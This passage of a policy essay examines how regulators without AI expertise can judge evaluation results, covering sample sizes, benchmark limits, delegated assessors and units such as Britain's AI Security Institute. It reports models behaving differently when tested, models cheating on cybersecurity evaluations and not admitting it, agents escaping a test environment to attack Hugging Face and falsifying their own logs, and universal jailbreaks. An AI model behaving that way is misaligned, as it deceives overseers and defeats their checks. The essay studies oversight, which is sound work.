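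Tightening the limit takes much more of the pharmacist's time. If she needs five minutes per draft, 300 drafts take 25 hours. A limit of one in 10,000 would require 30,000 drafts without a dangerous one, or 2,500 hours, well over a year's work for one person. The hospital could use software to mark the drafts, but then the pharmacist would have to check the software's marking. A small hospital might sensibly settle for the 300 drafts and keep requiring the doctor's signature.

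The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Running thirty cases ten times each counts as 300 trials, but gives little information about other patients.

### Tests that a model recognises

Even a large and realistic test can mislead if the model behaves differently when tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that AI systems are losing some of the properties that let people oversee them, and reports that models sometimes act differently when monitored. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one test before release.

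Anthropic's own audit of the model came closer to measuring whether it acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than just considering it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) describes how investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, they linked the model's treatment of the situation as a test to a concrete choice it made. The figures for three earlier Claude models were 32% to 36%. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

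If a prescribing agent takes more care over cases that look like a test, the hospital's 300 clean drafts put no upper limit on its failure rate on the ward. Running 3,000 cases would only measure its test behaviour more precisely. The hospital's best remedy is to make testing and use look the same to the agent, for example through shadow deployment on live cases. It could then keep checking a sample of drafts after launch, without giving the agent any sign of which ones.

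### Averages that hide weak spots

A high score can also hide a weakness that matters in a particular job. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

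The gap was much larger for some other models. One could solve nearly every family given several chances, but was consistently right on fewer than one in five. A hospital wants to know whether the agent will succeed every time, but developers usually publish figures closer to the higher result, because ordinary benchmarks measure whether a model can do something at all.

The test consists of questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so 85.8% doesn't show how often models fail in everyday work. The pattern of mistakes is more useful. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text. A prescribing agent may be fine with typed records but much worse with photographs of handwritten drug charts. A score on a medical exam, which is mostly text, would not reveal this, but a pharmacist who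 knows that one ward still uses paper charts might think to check.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. In May, the AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly 100% of the longest tasks in one of its sets of cybersecurity tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that point, the test can't show how much more capable a model is. The institute cautioned that no single benchmark result is a precise measure of capability. It could notice the problem because its staff had built the tests and knew their limits, whereas a city official who received only the scores would see two equally excellent results.

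### When the proxy becomes the target

An indicator can work well until somebody has a reason to manipulate it, a problem known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. New York's impact ratio has this problem because an employer can get a good ratio from pooled or random data. The Chinese pass rates have it too if a provider trains its model on the questions it will use for its filing.

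With AI, this can happen without the developer intending it. The AI Security Institute ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five tried to cheat, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some looked up answers online. When the researchers asked afterwards, the models both identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, and the institute relies on people as well as software to catch it. A regulator that bought a ready-made test and read off the result would not have that check.

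A test score may be too high or too low, depending on what it is used for. A company wants a high score on a test of medical knowledge, but may want a low one on a test of dangerous abilities that triggers extra duties. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer could change a benchmark score to avoid regulation with little effect on the model's abilities, whereas cutting training compute would also make the model weaker. This advantage of compute disappears close to the threshold. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁴, give up very little capability and avoid the EU's presumption. If regulators saw several models land just below 10²⁵, they would have good reason to look at those models first.

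Repeated testing causes a less obvious version of the same problem. Suppose a vendor finds one dangerous draft in 300, fixes that case, reruns the same 300 and finds no dangerous drafts. The vendor knows only that this particular mistake is gone, and would need 300 new cases to use the 1% limit again. A hospital can ensure there are new cases by withholding some of its own from the vendor, which takes much less work than writing a test from scratch.

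### Questions to ask before relying on a number

A body without AI expertise can safely use a proxy when a wrong answer does little harm and somebody can correct it later. A city with 200 AI tools could choose the first 20 to review by their category of use. If it picks the wrong 20, it can review others next year. Using one score to approve a prescribing agent that works without a doctor would be reckless, because a mistake would harm patients before anyone found it.

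Between these cases, much depends on where the number came from. The hospital could put the following questions to the agent's vendor:

1. Who ran the test, and who chose which results to publish? If the vendor did both, the hospital should ask for the results it left out.
2. Which version did they test, with what settings and tools? A score from before the last model update may describe a different product.
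3. How many separate cases were there, how many failures, and what kind? The hospital needs allergy errors counted separately from spelling errors.
4. Did the cases look like ours? An agent tested on typed records of healthy adults hasn't been tested on paper charts or on kidney patients.
5. Could the model have seen the questions before, looked up the answers or recognised the test? If the vendor hasn't checked, the hospital should give the score less weight.

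A pharmacist could judge the answers about the cases and the failures without knowing how the model works, but the hospital may need technical help with the answers about versions and test recognition. If the vendor can't answer those questions, the hospital can still run the model in shadow deployment for a few months and count its mistakes. That may not produce enough cases to assess a rare but fatal error, in which case the doctor should keep signing.

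## What happens when firms and private assessors make the judgement?

Regulators often rely on the judgement of the industries they oversee, much as a hospital relies on a vendor's judgement when it asks for the vendor's test results. A regulator can let a firm assess its own product, let it hire an outside assessor, or let it choose an assessor licensed by the state. All three options save the regulator work, but the regulator still needs to know enough to check the result.

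| Who judges | Example | What the regulator must still know |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | A vendor tests its own recruitment agent and signs a declaration | Whether the tests could have found the faults that matter, and whether the product has changed since |
| An assessor the firm hires | A yearly bias audit in New York City | The same, plus what the firm asked the assessor to examine and what it held back |
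| An assessor the state licenses | California's planned verification organisations | Whether the assessor's verdicts are right, which means rechecking some of them |

Aviation regulators have delegated judgements like these for decades, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how the arrangement can fail.

### Boeing's staff and the FAA

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new airliner before airlines can fly it. It has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to make many of the findings on its behalf. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the company's authorised unit of about 1,500.

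The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose back down by moving part of the tail. MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

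Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. The first version worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail surface by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training said they did not.

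The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA was not involved enough, and did not know enough about MCAS, to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. The documents Boeing had submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function.

Two Boeing technical pilots also deceived the FAA about MCAS, as the company admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that 39% of the authorised Boeing employees who answered an internal survey had perceived undue pressure. More FAA engineers might have asked why a system that could move the tail so far relied on one sensor, though they would not have stopped the deception.

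In December 2020 Congress changed the law to make manufacturers tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the controls without the pilot's input. The FAA now approves the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and companies face penalties for interfering with them. The FAA can't delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. Congress kept delegation but authorised money for the FAA to hire more engineers and software specialists. An expert panel set up under the law found in 2024 that even after Boeing reorganised its unit of these employees, it could still retaliate against them through pay and furloughs.

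### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like Boeing, an AI developer knows far more about its product than any official does, and the product can change after the official has formed a view of it. An agency that approved an AI recruitment agent in March could have outdated information by June, like the FAA engineers who were still relying on the 0.6-degree figure. Employees who assess their own company's AI product are also likely to face similar pressure.

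AI regulators are in a weaker position than the FAA was in several ways. The FAA had detailed standards, employed people who had worked on aircraft for their whole careers, and could refuse to certify the aircraft, whereas most regulators that judge AI cannot veto a product. An AI model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, which an aircraft can't do. After a crash, independent investigators have legal powers and a flight recorder, but nobody investigates when an AI recruitment agent wrongly rejects an applicant.

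But the FAA relied on delegation during decades when American airliners became very safe. That is good evidence that delegation can work when the regulator has strong standards, a veto and some experts of its own, and when investigators study the failures.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies in the EU

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on self-assessment. In seven of the eight sensitive areas in Annex III, including hiring, providers check their own systems against the Act's requirements and sign a declaration. In the eighth, biometrics, which includes facial recognition, a provider needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless it has fully applied agreed European standards. If the police or immigration authorities will use the biometric system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. In many countries that authority may be a data protection office, which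 would have to judge facial recognition software with its own staff.

AI inside a product such as a medical device generally goes through the same assessment as the product. If a notified body already assesses the product, it also checks the AI.

The Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider and to employ enough people with knowledge of AI and data. They must also be able to judge any work they subcontract. But a state has to set up a notifying authority before it can designate notified bodies, and many states were slow to appoint their AI authorities, so there may be few assessors at first. The EU had a similar shortage when stricter rules for medical devices took effect in 2021. States had designated only about 20 notified bodies under those rules by then, and lawmakers later extended the deadlines, partly because assessors couldn't keep up.

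A notified body can also miss a serious problem. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, was certifying its quality system. The inspectors announced their visits, so staff could hide the silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the implants themselves, although they had to act on signs that something was wrong. The EU's newer device rules require unannounced visits. A recruitment vendor could deceive an assessor even more easily, by supplying a well-behaved version of its agent for the test.

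### Britain's market for assurance

The British government hopes that a larger and more professional industry will produce better assessors. In September 2025 it published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance (audits, tests and certificates). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports the government's estimate that the domestic industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, up from more than £1 billion now. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, about 1% of what the industry currently contributes to the economy each year.

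The roadmap acknowledged that buyers find it hard to judge the quality of assurance, that skilled people are scarce, and that assessors often can't get the information they need. The government first convened a group to work on a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need, with professional certification to follow. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the UK Accreditation Service to certify firms that meet requirements written with the AI Security Institute's help. That would give a hospital a list of approved assessors. But an accreditor can only check assessors against a method that has been shown to work, and for many questions about AI models no such method exists yet.

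### Who investigated the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI invited two non-profits to investigate. One was METR, which evaluates AI models, and the other was Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. No regulator led the outside investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the two organisations published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

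For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They established that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They also found that an agent had falsified small parts of its own log in roughly 7% of the records they evaluated, which would matter to a regulator relying on such logs.

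OpenAI invited the researchers for two days, then asked them back twice, once to answer questions and once after they pointed out that their data were incomplete. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, said their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. An inspector who left after the planned two days could have published a confident but wrong account.

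OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates the researchers would cover, which left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks that intrusion probably matters more for judging how severe the incident was. OpenAI's internal investigation and its planned fixes were also out of scope. The company could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms, though METR could say whether it thought anything important was missing. METR said nothing important was missing apart from what the report noted.

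METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for one investigation. That is close to 2% of the yearly budget of Britain's equality regulator. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, says in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) that only people who can afford to run AI models will be able to hold the developers to account.

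METR refused a fee but was still not independent of OpenAI, because it needed the company's permission for access. Its researchers wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, although they stood by their conclusions. I find this admission more informative than a claim of independence would have been. It also supports their later request, reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, for outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and to be able to run the models and analyse training data.

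The researchers also had too much material to read, so they used AI agents to analyse it, mostly running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR reports that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing, and that it could not rule out deliberate deception. Aviation inspectors have not faced these problems, and a sector regulator with no AI staff would have had trouble noticing them.

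### Licensing private assessors

If firms choose their assessors, they may choose lenient ones. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a system of private regulators that tries to deal with this. A government commission would license several private bodies, which would write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary, and developers who joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

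The commission can revoke a body's licence for negligence, and every developer that the body certified then loses its legal protection. Ball expects this to keep developers away from a lax body, since one careless client could make them all lose protection. But if a body had certified ten developers and one was careless, revoking the licence would also strip protection from the other nine, which might have done nothing wrong. The more developers a body certified, the harder it would be for officials to revoke its licence.

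Ball argues that competing private bodies could adapt faster than a government agency and invent better methods, including using AI to audit AI. He accepts that many of the people with the right skills will come from the companies under review, and suggests making them sell their stock in those companies and limiting how much of the staff they make up. The government can let these bodies set the standards, but the commission still needs people who can tell whether an applicant's tests work.

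California passed a weaker version in September 2026. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source. An early version of the bill presumed that a certified developer who was sued had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, and no company has to have one (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

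Under the law, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organisations". They must show technical expertise and manage conflicts of interest. The company under assessment may pay them at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But an assessor may still go easy on a client because it wants to be hired again.

The agency will have to judge these assessors without the expert commission on AI standards and safety that the bill's drafters had planned. Amendments in August removed it, along with the instruction for the state to write minimum standards, according to the software industry group BSA. BSA welcomed the change and prefers tools such as impact assessments, which companies can do themselves. In place of the commission, the agency will consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.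 Each assessor must report once a year on its methods, funding and governance. The law doesn't require it to report how many systems failed, so an assessor that never failed one could still comply.

A companion law requires AI auditors to register. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they may not check their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited matter at the client within the past 12 months. These rules are easy to enforce because an official can check work histories and dates without testing the model. They exclude some auditors with conflicts of interest but do little to ensure competence.

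Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. From January 2028 the largest developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the full reports will go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Neither is an AI regulator. New York requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough to fall under its law. TechNet, an industry group, complained in WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) that Illinois would have private actors make "highly subjective determinations". That is a fair description of current AI testing, but it applies equally to a company judging itself.

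### An industry body like FINRA

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a single industry body in July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by the industry and supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would at first share new models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Participation would later become a condition of selling in the United States.

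The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI praised the idea, and the Trump administration considered a similar plan. But by August a draft executive order had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have instead signed an accord with the administration, promising to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). President Trump called the accord morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

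An industry body could hire people with rare skills quickly and at industry salaries. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), two of whom were senior AI officials in the US government, think the model could work but want to change who pays for what. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many of those ratings turned out to be far too generous. Nguyen and colleagues would use only neutral money to write the safety standards, let the industry pay for shared testing equipment, and have institutions with a public mission do the testing. They would also write model access into the funding agreements so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw it.

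An evaluator that holds unreleased models from every major developer would also be a target for spies. Attackers used a stolen METR API key to consume about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. METR found no evidence that they had reached sensitive information.

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) object that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and answers to an expert agency that can overrule it, whereas the United States has no such laws or agency for AI. They also cite Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation and finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even under SEC oversight. As with the FAA and Boeing, the private body is only part of the system, and an AI version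 would have to work without the public part.

### Telling good assurance from bad

Firms and private assessors offer speed and skills that most regulators lack, and METR's researchers learned more in six days than a city agency could have. A regulator with few experts would still need to tell a good report from a bad one, and there is some evidence from another field that it can. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured the pollution again for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%.

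The researchers then ran an experiment in which some plants got auditors who were chosen at random and paid from a central pool, and technical staff rechecked some of the readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. The regulator needed only enough experts to do the rechecks, not to audit every plant.

AI regulators could copy this. If an assessor had approved 200 recruitment agents and 20 of the approvals were wrong, a regulator that properly retested 20 agents at random would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one bad approval, with a tenth of the work of retesting them all. New York's State Comptroller did something similar when his staff rechecked the city's reviews of bias audits.

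The method is harder to apply to AI than to pollution, because two competent testers may disagree about whether an agent treats applicants fairly, while anyone with the right instrument can measure the smoke from a chimney. Retesting works best for clear-cut faults, such as a missing allergy warning or a request for extra references that only some applicants receive. To assess how people could misuse a general-purpose model, a sector regulator would need access to the model and testers with skills closer to METR's.

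An agency without testers could still choose the assessor itself and make the vendor pay, since this needs no technical skill.

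## Can central expert units supply the missing expertise?

Testing a general-purpose model properly requires access that developers give to few outsiders and skills that few public bodies can afford. Several governments have a central expert unit with both. If the unit shares its findings, a medicines regulator needs only a few people who can understand them, much as the pollution regulator in Gujarat needed only enough engineers for its rechecks.

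### From an unreleased model to a published result

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, or about one a month, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Each test depends on a voluntary agreement by the developer to give access before launch. CAISI, the American unit, says that developers frequently hand over a version whose safeguards they have weakened or removed. Testers need that version because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents will fail a chemistry test even if it could answer the questions. They also need the finished version to test whether its safeguards work.

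AISI measures models' cyber ability with tasks graded by the experience a human would need to complete them. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models completed under 9% of apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025, when a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. By May 2026, one of AISI's sets of tasks was almost too easy to measure the best models.

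The testers also attack the safeguards by looking for a "universal jailbreak", a general trick for getting round a model's rules. The time AISI needed to find one rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. But AISI has found some way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

The developer can then fix the flaws before launch, though AISI cannot make it do so. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. The documents list none found by the American unit.

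Other officials and the public usually see less than the developer does. In the United States, specialists from other agencies can join the tests, some of which take place in classified settings. AISI publishes some evaluations, such as one of GPT-5.5's cyber abilities in April 2026. It also publishes a regular report on trends, which deliberately makes no policy recommendations. A hospital manager who reads the trends report will learn how fast models are improving, but will have to work out for herself what that means for a prescribing agent.

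### Money, people and powers

The units in Britain, the United States and the European Union differ widely in what they can spend and what they can order a developer to do.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $80 million a year | About $10 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| People | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's staff | More than 125 in all, plus 60 outside experts |
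| Access before release | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements and a voluntary review framework | No legal right |
| Powers after release | None | None of its own | Demand documents, test the model, order changes, fine the developer |

The British and American budget figures come from the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), which puts AISI's allocation at about eight times the American centre's. Transformer puts it at almost six times, perhaps because it used another year's budget.

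AISI spends much of its money on people whom the civil service could not normally afford. Its 2025 job advertisements offered a technical allowance on top of the ordinary salary, for a total of up to about £145,000. That is more than the EU's AI Office pays, but well below the bottom of the range that Gardhouse and colleagues gave for senior technical staff at leading AI companies' European offices. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government anyway, and point to the Civil Service Commission's support for urgent specialist recruitment.

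The American centre has had less money and far less stability. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

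President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. The centre takes part in this testing, but outsiders can't tell how large its role is. In August, five senators complained that the standards for judging a model's risk were opaque (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A month later, a group of advocacy organisations asked the president to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The review also covers only "closed" models, which developers keep under their own control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Testing before release matters more for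 open models, because a developer can't take them back once they are released.

Ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The centre, which is part of Lutnick's department, seems to have tested the technology only days earlier. Transformer nevertheless attributes the decision to a struggle between people close to the president, in which the test results had little influence. The government had strong legal powers and good testers, but no one was required to take the testers' results into account.

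In Europe the AI Office has the legal powers itself. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to demand a developer's documents, test a general-purpose model directly or appoint outside experts to do it, and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office has more than 125 staff, but some are lawyers, economists and administrators rather than testers. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises it and can send it a formal alert when a model seems dangerous.

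However, the AI Act does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission has no clear right to see one early. For the most sensitive models, it has relied on negotiation. On 10 September, nine days after Mythos 5.1 came out, Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that Anthropic had let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, use Mythos 5 after talks with the Commission.

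### Seventeen days without new models

AISI was losing access at about the same time. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for approved partners only, without letting AISI test it first, although similar American organisations could. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first Anthropic model that AISI had missed. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had told the institute no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to The Indian Express. De Zoete added that AISI still saw some of the most capable models early and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

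On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, in a story carried by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. That week, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations General Assembly in New York that AISI should play a leading role in AI safety.

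The American government's explanation was that it wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. It had some reason to worry, because CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* notes that Australian officials had disclosed, the day before Politico's story, that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal in June. But the argument is odd for models the companies had already launched, since British testers are a much smaller risk than the general public. The senior American official who defended the request also told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model." That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra, or with a British minister's statement to the House of Lords in June, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that AISI had seen both Mythos and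 Fable before release.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed the next day that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

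The usual figure of 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the real interruption may have been longer or shorter. For Mythos 5.1, the interruption had already lasted 40 days by 11 October, and Narayan did not say whether AISI had since received that model. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

AISI probably missed one round of launches. It could still buy access to models on public sale, but only with the safeguards on, and customers would already have been exposed to any flaw it found. I know of no harm that resulted. The larger damage was to AISI's reliability, since a regulator that plans to rely on its results now has to allow for months in which there are none. Narayan himself said that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

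Others had warned of this before September. After the June export controls, Robert Trager of the University of Oxford said that Parliament should ask whether the country had "reliable, sovereign access" to frontier AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI would need legislation to compel companies to share models, and in June a peer asked in the Lords for the institute to be given a statutory power to delay launches. Such a law would help if a company were reluctant to cooperate, but much less if the White House objected, because a developer ordered by Britain to share a model and by the US not to would probably obey the US and launch later in Britain, or not at all.

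### What reaches the sector regulators

The British government's position is that existing regulators oversee AI where people use it, and that AISI's findings will inform them (Westminster Brief). Finance shows how this can work. In May, when banks and regulators needed to understand Claude Mythos, the industry group that the Bank of England co-chairs brought together firms, authorities, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In June the group published guidance that the NCSC helped develop. Bailey (2026), the Bank's governor, described this work in a letter of 9 July to the chair of the Treasury Committee, and cited AISI's test of GPT-5.5 as evidence that Mythos was no longer the only model of its kind. The Bank's stability report that month also used AISI's results (UK Finance, 2026).

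Bailey's letter also shows what a sector regulator can add to a test result. He wrote that success in a simulated environment does not prove that a model could reliably attack a well-defended bank. He also extended the joint statement's point about hurried software fixes, warning that a much larger flow of them could itself disrupt the financial system, even if no criminal used the models. The Bank is now considering whether its recovery standards are high enough, including whether some firms should be able to rebuild a critical system from scratch in an isolated environment. The test results may have led it to consider this sooner.

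AISI gave the Bank published evidence, guidance and a seat at meetings. Bailey does not mention any secondments, or AISI testing any bank's own AI system. His supervisors could manage with this because they already had people who understood both cyber risk and banks. Ofcom, with its own AI specialists, is in a similar position.

The closest partnership is in policing. In February 2025 AISI set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Narayan has also had a task force to protect government systems since October. It followed two pilots that used frontier AI and found more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

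The help announced for hospitals and councils is mostly protection from attack. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the latest Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It doesn't say how much of that goes to AISI. Better cyber defences make a council safer, but they don't help it judge whether a chatbot it wants to buy gives tenants bad advice.

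AISI's results are much more useful to some regulators than to others because they measure particular dangers. A rise in the share of hacking tasks that a model can finish is immediately relevant to a bank supervisor or an energy regulator, but it does not help a medicines regulator judge how often the model forgets an allergy. The time needed to find a jailbreak is partly relevant to a medicines regulator. Few patients would spend seven hours trying to trick a prescribing agent, but someone who wants opioids to sell might, and might then share the method with others.

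Central expert units also need information from the sectors where AI is used, because agents can behave differently outside the laboratory. In March 2026 a parliamentary question recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how AISI would systematically learn about AI incidents in critical national infrastructure. Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government has promised to pass, essential services such as health, energy and water would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That would cover a hacked hospital, but not necessarily an AI system that went wrong without an attack.

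Under the EU's AI Act, national market surveillance authorities have a formal right to call on the scientific panel's experts, though their governments may have to pay a fee. In principle, an authority in a small state could have a leading researcher examine an AI agent used in recruitment. Nobody has tried this with the high-risk rules, which are not yet in force, and an authority with no technical staff might not know when to ask. New York City's consumer agency had an arrangement for technical help from the city's technology office but didn't use it.

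In the United States the results go mainly to the security agencies. The centre's inter-agency group, the TRAINS Taskforce, started in 2024 with members from defence, energy, homeland security and the National Institutes of Health, but none from the FDA or any bank supervisor. Other regulators could once hope to read the published results, but in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported doubts about whether the centre could go on sharing findings with the public. The Utah officials who oversee Doctronic's prescription system therefore get little from the centre, even though it may have tested the kind of model the system runs on.

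### The letter to the Prime Minister

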